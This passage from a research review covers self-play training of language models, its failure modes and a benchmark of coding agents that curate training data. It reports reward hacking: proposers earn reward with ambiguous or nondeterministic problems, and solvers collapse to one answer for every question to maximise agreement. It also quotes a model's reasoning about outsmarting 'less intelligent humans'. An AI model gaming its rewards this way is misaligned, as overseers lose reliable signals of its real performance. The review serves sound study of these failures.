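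None of these formulas prevents the proposer from writing the same good problem again and again. R-Zero groups questions that have many words and phrases in common, then lowers each question's reward by the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies, each loses 0.25. Without this penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8 in mathematics instead of 49.1. Absolute Zero instead shows the proposer its earlier programs. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these with a fixed prompt, the average score fell by 3 points.

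Majority voting can reward a wrong answer if most attempts share it. In one of SQLM's published samples, from after 20 training steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answer is about 235.69, but the solver dropped the fraction and answered 235, which training would reward if most attempts did the same. To check R-Zero's majority answers, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer samples of the generated questions. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's for 79% of the questions after the first of three iterations and for 63% after the third, as the questions got harder. R-Zero's data gate admits only questions on which three to seven of ten attempts agree, partly because very low agreement often means the question itself is faulty.

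For programming, SQLM's proposer writes five unit tests with each problem and earns its reward if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. If one of the tests is wrong, a perfect solution passes only four of the five, so the proposer gets the same full reward for a faulty test as for a hard problem.

### What the solvers gained

Researchers tested these systems on small models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. The fourth column shows the results when the solver trained on self-written problems but the proposer was not trained.

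| System and starting model | Test | Before | Proposer not trained | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Code and mathematics average | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Code and mathematics average | 40.2 | – | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero, Llama-3.1-8B | Code and mathematics average | 16.0 | – | 19.2 |
| SQLM, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
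| SQLM, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| SQLM, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Codeforces programming problems | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | Seven mathematics tests | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their Coder model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, by 1.8 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems, but it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that same starting model, about the same as Alibaba's instruction-tuned version (46.7). On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that used human-written problems also did slightly better than Absolute Zero, scoring 20.5. But when both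 started from the Coder model, Absolute Zero was well ahead of the best rival trained on human-written problems, which scored 44.3. Training on self-written problems can therefore work about as well as training on thousands of human-written ones, and which works better depends largely on the starting model.

The Coder model's average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Other models trained on coding problems gained less than a point in mathematics. Some of the rise may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since the Coder model had no earlier instruction tuning. Larger Coder models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

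To check how much of SQLM's improvement came from the form of the answers, Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver for correct formatting alone. Its score rose from 79.1% to 82.6% on multiplication, a small part of the full gain, but from 44.0% to 55.3% on linear equations, about 70% of the full gain. They conclude that self-play brings real gains in reasoning, but the multiplication result supports this much better than the linear equations result, especially since that test had only 100 questions. They also report the best test score reached at any point in 100 training steps, which makes the results look somewhat better than a developer would get by choosing a stopping point in advance.

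The R-Zero averages above come from the paper's results table. Its abstract gives a smaller gain for the 4-billion-parameter model, 6.5 points instead of 7.4. When Huang and colleagues trained that model on a human-labelled mathematics dataset instead, its seven scores averaged about 50.6, slightly more than R-Zero's 49.9. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labelled data gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on that data alone. Practice in mathematics also raised the same model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 26.3 to 31.2.

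### How much does training the proposer add?

These systems keep much of their gain when the proposer isn't trained, even though a proposer that learns what to write is their main attraction. Without proposer training, Absolute Zero kept 5.6 points of its 7-point gain on plain Qwen2.5-7B. SQLM kept about nine tenths of its gain in multiplication, a loss smaller than the variation between its training runs, but only a third of its gain on Codeforces. R-Zero kept a third of its gain with the 4-billion-parameter model and two thirds with the 8-billion-parameter one.

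A large share of the benefit therefore comes from having plenty of new problems and a way to grade them. The comparison slightly understates the proposer's importance in Absolute Zero and SQLM, where one network both proposes and solves problems. Even when its proposals aren't rewarded, training that network to solve problems also changes the problems it writes.

Chen and colleagues also tried having the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training began, instead of one at a time during training. They asked for a wide range of difficulty, but these problems were less varied, and the solver learned less from them. They suspect that a model can't do much with an instruction such as "generate diverse" problems and needs a measurement of how hard its problems are.

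It is less clear whether one network should both write and solve the problems. R-Zero uses two copies of the same starting model and trains them in turn. When Huang and colleagues used one network for both roles, the mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first iteration, while the two-network version kept improving until the third and reached 49.1. The single network's majority answers were also wrong more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network may be overconfident about problems it wrote itself. This may be less of a problem for Absolute Zero, which gets its reference answers by running Python code.

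### SOAR: rewarding measured progress

All these rewards depend on a problem's difficulty, which does not show whether practice on it helps with other problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, Meta and New York University, introduces SOAR, a method that rewards the proposer (the "teacher") for the progress of the solver (the "student") on real problems. Both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The real problems come from MATH and HARP, two collections of competition mathematics, and are limited to those that the model failed in all 128 attempts.

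In each round, the teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. A copy of the student trains briefly on each set, for 10 steps, and then tries 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set X is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before.

If the student solved one of the 64 hard problems before training and three after, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. To reduce the effect of luck, the system trains several copies on each set and averages the results. All 64 questions in the set receive the same reward, so a useless question can be rewarded because others in its set helped the student. (*CompassPlay* (2026) instead scores each question individually.) The student then returns to its earlier state. Once the average reward over three rounds passes 0.01, the best newly trained student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to help that one improve.

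The teacher has no access to the hard problems, so it has to find out by trial which easier ones help. A simple calculation shows why easier problems might help. Suppose a problem takes 16 steps and the student gets each step right 70% of the time. The student then solves the whole problem with probability 0.7<sup>16</sup>, or 0.3%, and eight attempts include a correct one less than 3% of the time. For a problem with only four such steps, those figures rise to 24% (0.7<sup>4</sup>) and 89%. If practice on short problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the student solves the 16-step problem 19% of the time.

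The learner in Rajaraman and colleagues' *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* uses a fixed algorithm to produce its shorter problems. SOAR's teacher has no such algorithm, and it is not guaranteed to find useful problems.

In tests, the teacher's questions often helped the student. Sundaram and colleagues measured the share of held-out hard problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts. Students that trained only on the hard MATH problems solved 9.6%. Adding the teacher's questions raised the share solved by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points on HARP. Training on the hard problems alone, but with four times as many attempts per problem, added only 2.8 points on MATH. The teacher's questions also helped with OlympiadBench, a collection the teacher had not trained for. The student still solved few of the hard MATH problems on a single attempt, although its success rate roughly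 quadrupled from 0.5%.

SOAR is most useful in fields where nobody has written suitable easier problems, and a developer who already has such problems may not need it. Adding the 6,750 ordinary MATH training problems improved results more than adding the teacher's questions, which achieved 75% of that gain on MATH and 50% on HARP. Adding 128 real problems chosen at random worked about as well as adding all 6,750.

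It also takes a lot of computation. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, each round required 16 short training runs, and 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds, which at the same rate would take about 1,100 GPU-hours to produce a few hundred questions.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

Nobody checks the answers that SOAR's teacher writes. Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judge the questions that had helped the student most. By its judgment, 63% were well posed but only 32.8% had a fully correct solution.

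For comparison, the team also trained three teachers with a reward for moderate difficulty, as in the earlier systems. More of their solutions were correct (55%), but their questions helped students less, and one teacher's questions led to little or no progress. The questions were also far less varied. By one measure, 128 of them contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with about 32 in 128 questions from the SOAR teacher trained on MATH.

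Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a student that is stuck, clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers. This is hard to explain fully, because a student that trains on a wrong answer earns a reward only by reaching the same wrong answer. The one third of questions that had correct solutions may account for most of the improvement. The training was also very short, with no improved student using more than 256 questions, so the finding is little evidence that longer training on wrong answers would help.

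When Sundaram and colleagues gave the hard problems to SOAR's trained teacher, it did no better than the original model. They take this as evidence that writing helpful problems and solving hard ones are largely separate abilities. The untrained model could already write questions that helped in some runs, and training made it do so more reliably.

### Other ways to steer the proposer

SOAR uses real problems only to calculate the reward, whereas *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) shows the proposer real programming problems that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve. The proposer writes an easier version of one, then a harder version of that, so that the problems gradually approach the original. This improved the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved at least once in 20 attempts by 2.5% compared with self-play without real problems as goals. The model also solved some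 of the original hard problems that every other method had failed to solve.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop. The proposer receives a few of them before it writes problems, and the solver trains on both human-written and machine-written problems of medium difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses guidance partly because problem quality declines in long runs if the proposer's reward depends only on the solver's performance.

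The method has spread beyond mathematics and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. The proposer writes questions that require different numbers of linked facts, and an external search system supplies the evidence. When the solver masters simple questions, the proposer receives less reward for them, so it moves on to questions that link more facts. *LongZero* (2026) lists further versions for games and agents.

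A model can also write study material instead of problems. SEAL, a 2025 system, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to generate its own fine-tuning data and directions for updating its weights. For the baker's problem, a proposer would write another word problem, while a model trained this way might write notes on division and specify how to train on them. The model therefore chooses some of the training settings that people choose in the other systems.

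### What people supply to "zero-data" systems

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have "zero data" in their titles. This means that people supply none of the problems or answers used in reinforcement learning, though they still provide much else.

| System | Source of the answers | Instructions about what to write | Real problems used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three types of question about programs | None |
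| SQLM | Majority vote, or unit tests by the proposer | A topic, such as linear equations | None |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Competition mathematics of a stated difficulty | None |
| SOAR | The teacher, and real answers to the hard problems | Question-and-answer pairs | Problems the model failed 128 times |

The largest human contribution is the starting model, which learned from a huge body of mostly human text before self-play began. In Absolute Zero, the Coder model finished well ahead of plain Qwen2.5-7B, although the two started within half a point of each other. The people who put more code into the Coder model's training had already made a curriculum decision that affected what self-play could achieve.

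People also choose or build the verifier, which determines the subjects a model can practise. Running Python can show what a program outputs, but not how good an essay is. Huang and colleagues note that R-Zero would be difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, where there is no single correct answer for the model's attempts to converge on.

Researchers also make decisions when they write the prompts. R-Zero's prompt, which is much like the one given to the Curriculum Scout, names branches of mathematics from algebra to calculus. SQLM's algebra prompt limits problems to linear equations with up to two variables and whole-number coefficients, and the test also consists of linear equations. Chen and colleagues say that they had to revise their prompts by hand, mainly to get unit tests in a usable format, and that this may have introduced bias.

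Finally, people choose the benchmarks, which can affect training even when no benchmark question is used in it. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations and then got sharply worse. Its majority votes could not reveal this, because the solver's answers can keep agreeing with each other while becoming less accurate. Huang and colleagues detected the decline using tests with known answers, and they report results from the third iteration.

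People may not read the problems or the reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SQLM has no safeguard to ensure that its questions are safe or sensible. Absolute Zero blocks some dangerous program packages but does not filter the model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found a passage in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They did not establish what caused the passage or whether it affected the model's behaviour, and they recommend that people keep overseeing such systems.

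## When does training on self-written tasks break down?

Like R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model, every other size of model that Huang and colleagues tried eventually declined, though larger models lasted longer. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration. Yang and colleagues describe the general danger that the solver, the proposer and whatever grades the answers will adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or falls.

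Training on self-written tasks can break down when the solver's majority vote confirms wrong answers, the proposer earns reward with broken problems, the problems become too alike, or new training erases old skills.

### Six wrong answers out of eight

Suppose the solver tries the baker's problem eight times. Six rollouts ignore the nine rolls she sold and answer four bags. The other two answer three, which is correct. The system has no stored answer to check against, so it treats the most common answer, four, as correct. Each wrong rollout gets a reward of 1 and each correct one gets 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO scores the wrong rollouts +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. A verifier with the true answer would flip the sign of every score. The update makes the mistake more common, so the most common answer is even more likely to be wrong next time.

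*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, even if that answer is wrong. This helps only on problems where the most likely answer is right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 60 problems and a 30% chance on each of 40 others, and that whenever it fails a given problem, it gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes every majority answer certain, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there. With 40 of the easier problems and 60 of the harder ones, the same process lowers accuracy from 46% to 40%. A proposer that keeps writing harder problems pushes the solver towards the second case.

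Self-made labels tend to get worse as problems get harder, as R-Zero's did. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority votes fell to 35% by the last of five rounds. Another labelling method, which has the model correct its own answers, also became less accurate but remained much more accurate than majority voting. In contrast, labels in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) became more accurate over three rounds, even as the selected problems got harder. However, its method uses existing problems, some of which have human-supplied answers.

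### One answer for every problem

Majority voting can also fail when people wrote all the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes, with 32 rollouts per problem. On two collections of problems, its peak performance was about as good as that of a model trained on the true answers. On a third, the 17,398 problems the DAPO team assembled, it did about as well at first, but its accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

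At the moment of the collapse, the reward from agreement suddenly rose because the model had started to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Giving one answer to everything guarantees full agreement and so earns the highest possible reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's rollouts agreed.

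Rising agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when models trained on majority votes than when they trained on true answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the problems, with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. The model was then close to its best on the other tests too. This preserves the gains but doesn't allow any more.
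- **Fixing the labels in advance.** The starting model voted on every problem once, and training used those answers throughout. Training was much more stable and the model did about as well as with continually updated votes.
- **Using easier problems.** The team kept the third of the problems on which the starting model agreed with itself most, or the third it most often got right. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and the models reached about the same accuracy as one trained on the full set with true answers.

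The last remedy fits the arithmetic above, since the majority is more likely to be right on easier problems. Fixed labels are harder to use in self-play, because the proposer keeps writing new problems and the starting model may not be able to solve them. Another approach is to reward an answer when it matches the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply as three models were trained, but it stayed stable with this method.

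Researchers still disagree about when training without known correct answers works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can track verified ones and tries to identify when they can replace a verifier. It also notes that some of the reported gains may come from test questions the model saw in pretraining.

### Broken problems that earn a high reward

A proposer rewarded for difficult problems can earn that reward by writing unclear ones. Suppose it writes the baker's problem without giving the number of rolls sold. The solver has to guess, and its answers vary. If half of them happen to agree, R-Zero's difficulty reward reaches its maximum, as it does for a clear problem that the solver gets right half the time. A confusing question may teach the solver nothing, and *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about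 images, criticises the reward for measuring only how confused the solver is.

R-Zero's data gate removes some of these questions by rejecting those with very low agreement. When Huang and colleagues removed the gate, the 4-billion-parameter model's average in general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7, almost back to the untrained model's score. Its mathematics average fell less, from 49.1 to 47.4. But the gate would still admit the incomplete problem about the baker if five of the ten guesses agreed.

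When the solver has to predict a program's output, the proposer can earn reward by writing programs with unpredictable output. For example, a program might print a set of words, which Python can list in a different order each time. The solver will usually fail, so the proposer scores highly if its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. Running each program twice, as Absolute Zero does, catches many of these programs.

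### Does the gate or the reward decide?

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent collapse by improving the reward. *Survive or Collapse* varies the data gate and the reward separately to test whether the gate matters more. In its main task, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model plays both roles.

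The gate lets a program into the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any response in a readable format gets in.

The solver's reward has two versions. The first is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The second uses no true answers, and each rollout's reward is the fraction of its group that gave the same answer. If six of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other two are correct, each wrong rollout earns 0.75 and each correct one earns 0.25.

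The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The researchers measured success either against Python's output or against the output the proposer claimed.

A second version of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. If x is 24 and y is 9, for instance, SUB(x, y) gives 15. The model hadn't learned this language in pretraining, and every valid expression has exactly one possible output. If training also collapses here, Python's quirks can't be the only cause.

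The table shows the accuracy of each version. "True output" means the result of actually running the program.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
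| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all the models trained with the gate learned, even when neither reward used the true output, but all those trained without it ended with almost no correct answers.

The ungated Python runs failed in two ways. With the agreement reward, the solver's rollouts agreed almost completely after about 200 steps, but nearly all of them were wrong. With the true-output reward, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on details like the order of a set or the display of decimals. Predicting those outputs correctly was largely luck, so the solver learned little from the reward.

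In the small language without the gate, models rewarded for agreement collapsed, but those rewarded for true outputs stayed near the starting score. The researchers explain that the language itself acts as a gate because it cannot produce ambiguous output, but the reward still determined whether the models collapsed in these runs. Their broader claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore applies to Python but not to every environment. The small language's gains with the gate on are also uncertain. Each test had 150 questions, so a score of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is much too large to be this kind of noise.

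Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, basing the proposer's reward on true outputs made the Python model collapse faster. The researchers suggest that this proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. True outputs did not clearly lower the final scores overall, since both Python models ended near zero and the small-language model scored higher with them (0.38 against 0.18).

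Valid problems may not be enough to make majority votes safe. The model trained by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed even though nearly all of its competition problems were presumably valid. The model in *Survive or Collapse* may have avoided this because its training penalized drift from the starting model more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The tasks and models also differ. The gate was enough to prevent collapse for one model on two narrow tasks over at most 700 steps, but longer training might still lead to collapse.

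### How many bad programs can get through?

The researchers also tried gates that always admit valid programs but admit a program that failed its test with probability ε, the leak rate. The gate is strict at ε = 0 and off at ε = 1. These runs used the agreement reward and the proposer's own claimed outputs.

At a leak rate of 5%, the solver's agreement on its training tasks was already much higher than its accuracy, and the gap grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on the output-prediction test hardly changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674 for the strict gate. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

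The collapse did not show up in a broader average that included other programming tests. At a leak rate of 40%, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only the average would have missed the model's complete failure at the task it was practising.

The share of bad programs in the pool depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. If half the proposer's programs are valid and 40% of the invalid ones get through, about 29% of the admitted programs are bad. If only a fifth are valid, about 62% are bad. So even at a fixed leak rate, the pool can fill with bad programs if the proposer starts to write more of them. This may be why self-play tolerates fewer errors than training on a fixed set of problems. *Survive or Collapse* cites earlier work on fixed problems in which training kept most of its gains with a verifier error rate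 of up to 15%.

### What a strict gate costs

A strict gate can leave the solver with little new material. Late in training with ε = 0, fewer than 1% of the proposer's 128 programs per step entered the pool, so the solver got roughly one new program per step. In the run with true outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly for 160 steps while new programs were arriving. It then learned more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

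Loosening the gate didn't solve this. The strict gate gave the best final scores, and leak rates of up to 20% did not noticeably increase the share of programs admitted. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was finding programs of the right difficulty for the solver, not the validity test.

Another run used the strict gate for 150 steps before raising the leak rate to 5%. By step 450, its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the model that kept the strict gate. This is hard to interpret because a model trained with a 5% leak from the beginning scored 0.668. Loosening the gate later may be more harmful than having the leak from the beginning, or the two runs with leaks may have differed by chance.

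A strict filter on self-written tasks also limits what the model can practise. Zhao and colleagues chose code for Absolute Zero partly because programs can express a wide range of tasks, but their test runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same, which rules out useful simulations that rely on random numbers. *Survive or Collapse* suggests occasionally adding tasks from outside when a model runs out of new problems, rather than loosening the filter.

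### When the problems become too alike

Even clear, correctly graded problems may teach the solver very little if they are all similar. Reinforcement learning leads the proposer to write more of the problem types that earn the most reward, so it tries the others less often. For example, suppose a proposer starts with half algebra and half geometry, and each update multiplies the odds of algebra by 1.1. After 50 updates, 99% of its problems will be algebra. In practice, the reward for algebra should fall as the solver improves, but by then the proposer may rarely write anything else.

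*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* measured how varied R-Zero's questions were during training. A score based on the variety of two-word phrases fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, despite R-Zero's penalty for repetition. The score then rose again, but mainly because the questions became much longer and so contained more distinct phrases. The later questions were also harder for the solver, which the researchers attribute mostly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

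That paper's remedy, R-Few, adds human-written examples to the loop. They come from either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 questions. With these examples added, the variety and length of the proposer's questions stayed roughly steady. The table compares average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
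|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A small share of human data helped both models, and the larger one slightly outscored a model trained on all the human data. But the solver also trained directly on the human examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from more varied questions. SPICE instead has the proposer write questions about real documents and takes the answers from those documents. It did best of the self-play methods on the smaller model. Its scores and Absolute Zero's come from another paper, so differences of about a point may be due to how the models were tested rather than to the training method.

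Tying the reward to real problems may also preserve variety, though it takes a lot of computation. SOAR's proposer, which was rewarded this way, wrote far more varied questions than proposers rewarded for moderate difficulty.

### Forgetting earlier lessons

A model stores all its skills in the same weights, so an update that teaches it something new can damage something it already knew. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with SEAL, which trains a model on notes that it writes itself. The model trained on its notes about eight passages, one passage at a time, and after each one they retested it on questions about the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those questions gradually declined with more updates, though it did not forget everything.

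SEAL bases its reward on real questions, which improves the notes the model writes. After training on its notes about a single passage, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 39.7% using notes it wrote before it learned to write better ones. However, the reward covers only the passage the model is currently studying, so it doesn't penalize forgetting the others.

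Learning many passages together may reduce forgetting. When the model trained on notes about 200 passages in a single run, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, only 3.2 points less than when it learned each passage separately. This wasn't a direct test of the remedy, because the model did not learn the passages in sequence. Zweiger and colleagues also suggest lowering the reward when accuracy on earlier tasks falls, but they did not test this. The existing reward already takes a lot of computation, at 30 to 45 seconds for each set of notes.

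Self-play can damage skills outside the subject the model is practising. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from an untrained proposer. The model's average mathematics score rose, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 59.0 to 54.1. With a trained proposer, it rose to 61.5 instead. In *Survive or Collapse*, the ungated Python models also lost much of their ability to write code and to work out a program's input from its output, while the gated models improved at both.

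## Can AI agents do the data researcher's job?

When self-play goes wrong, a person usually has to notice the falling scores, find the cause and change the data. Coding agents can now attempt this work. They run data experiments reliably and can match published selection methods, but they tend to keep adjusting the first approach that works unless their instructions require them to try something new.

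### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

In the main task of Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues had agents choose training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The agent may use 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 and gets ten attempts per session. The training procedure is fixed, and the score is the model's average over eight benchmarks.

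The model scores 28.8 without fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on the whole pool, a gain of 8.3 points. If the model scores S after training on selected data, the selection recovers (S − 28.8) / 8.3 of that gain.

| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.9 | 37% |
| ARDS (published method) | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS (published method) | 33.3 | 54% |
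| LESS (published method) | 33.6 | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 | 53% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |

Each agent's figure averages the best result from each of three sessions. Taking the best of several attempts inflates any method's score, and the best of ten random selections scored 32.5. Claude Code still scored more than a point higher than that.

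The agent's lead over the published methods is much smaller. LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tests, nearly matched the agent, finishing 0.1 points behind. It needs about ten times as much computation to choose the data as to train on it, which is about the same as ten iterations of the agent. The agent has a practical advantage, because somebody has to adapt a method like LESS by hand for each new task, while Kang and colleagues could give the same agent a different task with few changes.

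The pretraining task was to filter captioned images for a model that learns to match pictures with text. Claude Code clearly outperformed the best published filter. Training on its selections gave an average score of 0.166 over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the published filter and 0.134 for training on all the data.

The agents also rarely failed at the mechanics. In more than 500 iterations, fewer than ten crashed for reasons other than outside faults.

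### One session, step by step

The record of one Claude Code session shows where its 33.7 came from. The pool contains text-only conversations and image examples from five sources: COCO, GQA, VG, OCR-VQA and TextVQA. The last two involve reading text in pictures.

| Iteration | Data policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the sources, favour text-reading, drop text-only conversations | 33.06 |
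| 2 | Balance the sources and take the longest answers | 32.88 |
| 3 | Balance the sources and add 500 text-only conversations | 32.06 |
| 4 | 2,000 examples from each image source | 33.23 |
| 5 | More VG and GQA, less COCO and OCR-VQA | 32.56 |
| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each of the others | 33.63 |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each of the others | 32.95 |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, 2,250 each from OCR-VQA and TextVQA | 33.70 |
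| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, much more OCR-VQA and VG | 33.02 |
| 10 | 2,250 each from GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 |

From the fourth iteration on, the agent changed only how many examples came from each of the five image sources. It never assessed which examples within a source were worth including.

Some of these adjustments were probably responses to noise. Scores for random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, so two equally good training sets would often differ by 0.4. The drop of 0.7 between iterations 6 and 7 may be real, but the final gain of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from noise, and the agent still kept the change. RegMix and Olmix would have fitted a formula to well-spread trials, whereas Claude Code moved a few hundred examples at a time and checked the score.

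Kang and colleagues call this an execution–research gap. They point out that the behaviour is rational over a short session. If an agent has six attempts left, another adjustment has a fair chance of producing a small gain, while a completely new method may take several attempts to get working.

### Rules that changed the search

The researchers then varied the instructions. Two versions offered optional help, either a list of possible strategies or summaries of published methods. Two others required the agent to follow a rule in every iteration after the baseline. Under the evidence rule, the agent had to write down an observation from earlier results, a hypothesis, the effect it expected and the smallest change that would test the hypothesis. Under the adaptation rule, it had to pick a published method, explain why it applied and turn it into working code.

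| Instructions | Mean score | Best session | Tried a new kind of policy | Cited concrete evidence | Shallow changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Evidence rule | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Adaptation rule | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

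The optional help changed the agent's notes more than its actions. The agent named more sophisticated strategies in its notes, then went back to quotas and length limits.

Under the evidence rule, the agent's reasoning looked much better but its training data was worse, possibly because asking for the smallest change kept the agent close to where it started. A similar rule worked well in another version of the task, where Claude Code could also use a second model to rewrite examples. Claude Code had to study failed test questions before each round of rewriting. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the rewriting, it scored 34.1 after ten iterations and 34.7 after 20, compared with 32.6 for a fixed rewriting template. Knowing why the model fails may be more useful to an agent that can rewrite examples to address the failure than to one that has to find suitable examples in the pool.

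The adaptation rule led to the best selection, which scored 34.9. After several failures, the agent adapted a method called EL2N and chose examples on which the model had a high loss, since the model has the most left to learn from these. It then removed those with the highest loss on the answer, because such answers are often incoherent. (DoReMi deals with the same problem by subtracting a reference model's loss.) The agent's 10,000 examples beat 100,000 chosen by ICONS, which scored 34.5.

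That result came from one session. Others under the same rule scored as low as 32.6, and the average was only 0.3 points higher than without any rule. Only 20% of iterations improved on the previous policy, compared with 30% without the rule. The rule made the agent take bigger risks, one of which succeeded. Longer sessions of up to 50 iterations raised the average further and made the results less variable.

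The percentages in the table need some caution too, because Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels and was also the model behind the agent. In addition, an agent that must cite a paper each time will score highly for citing evidence, whether or not the paper was a sensible choice.

### Giving agents more of the job

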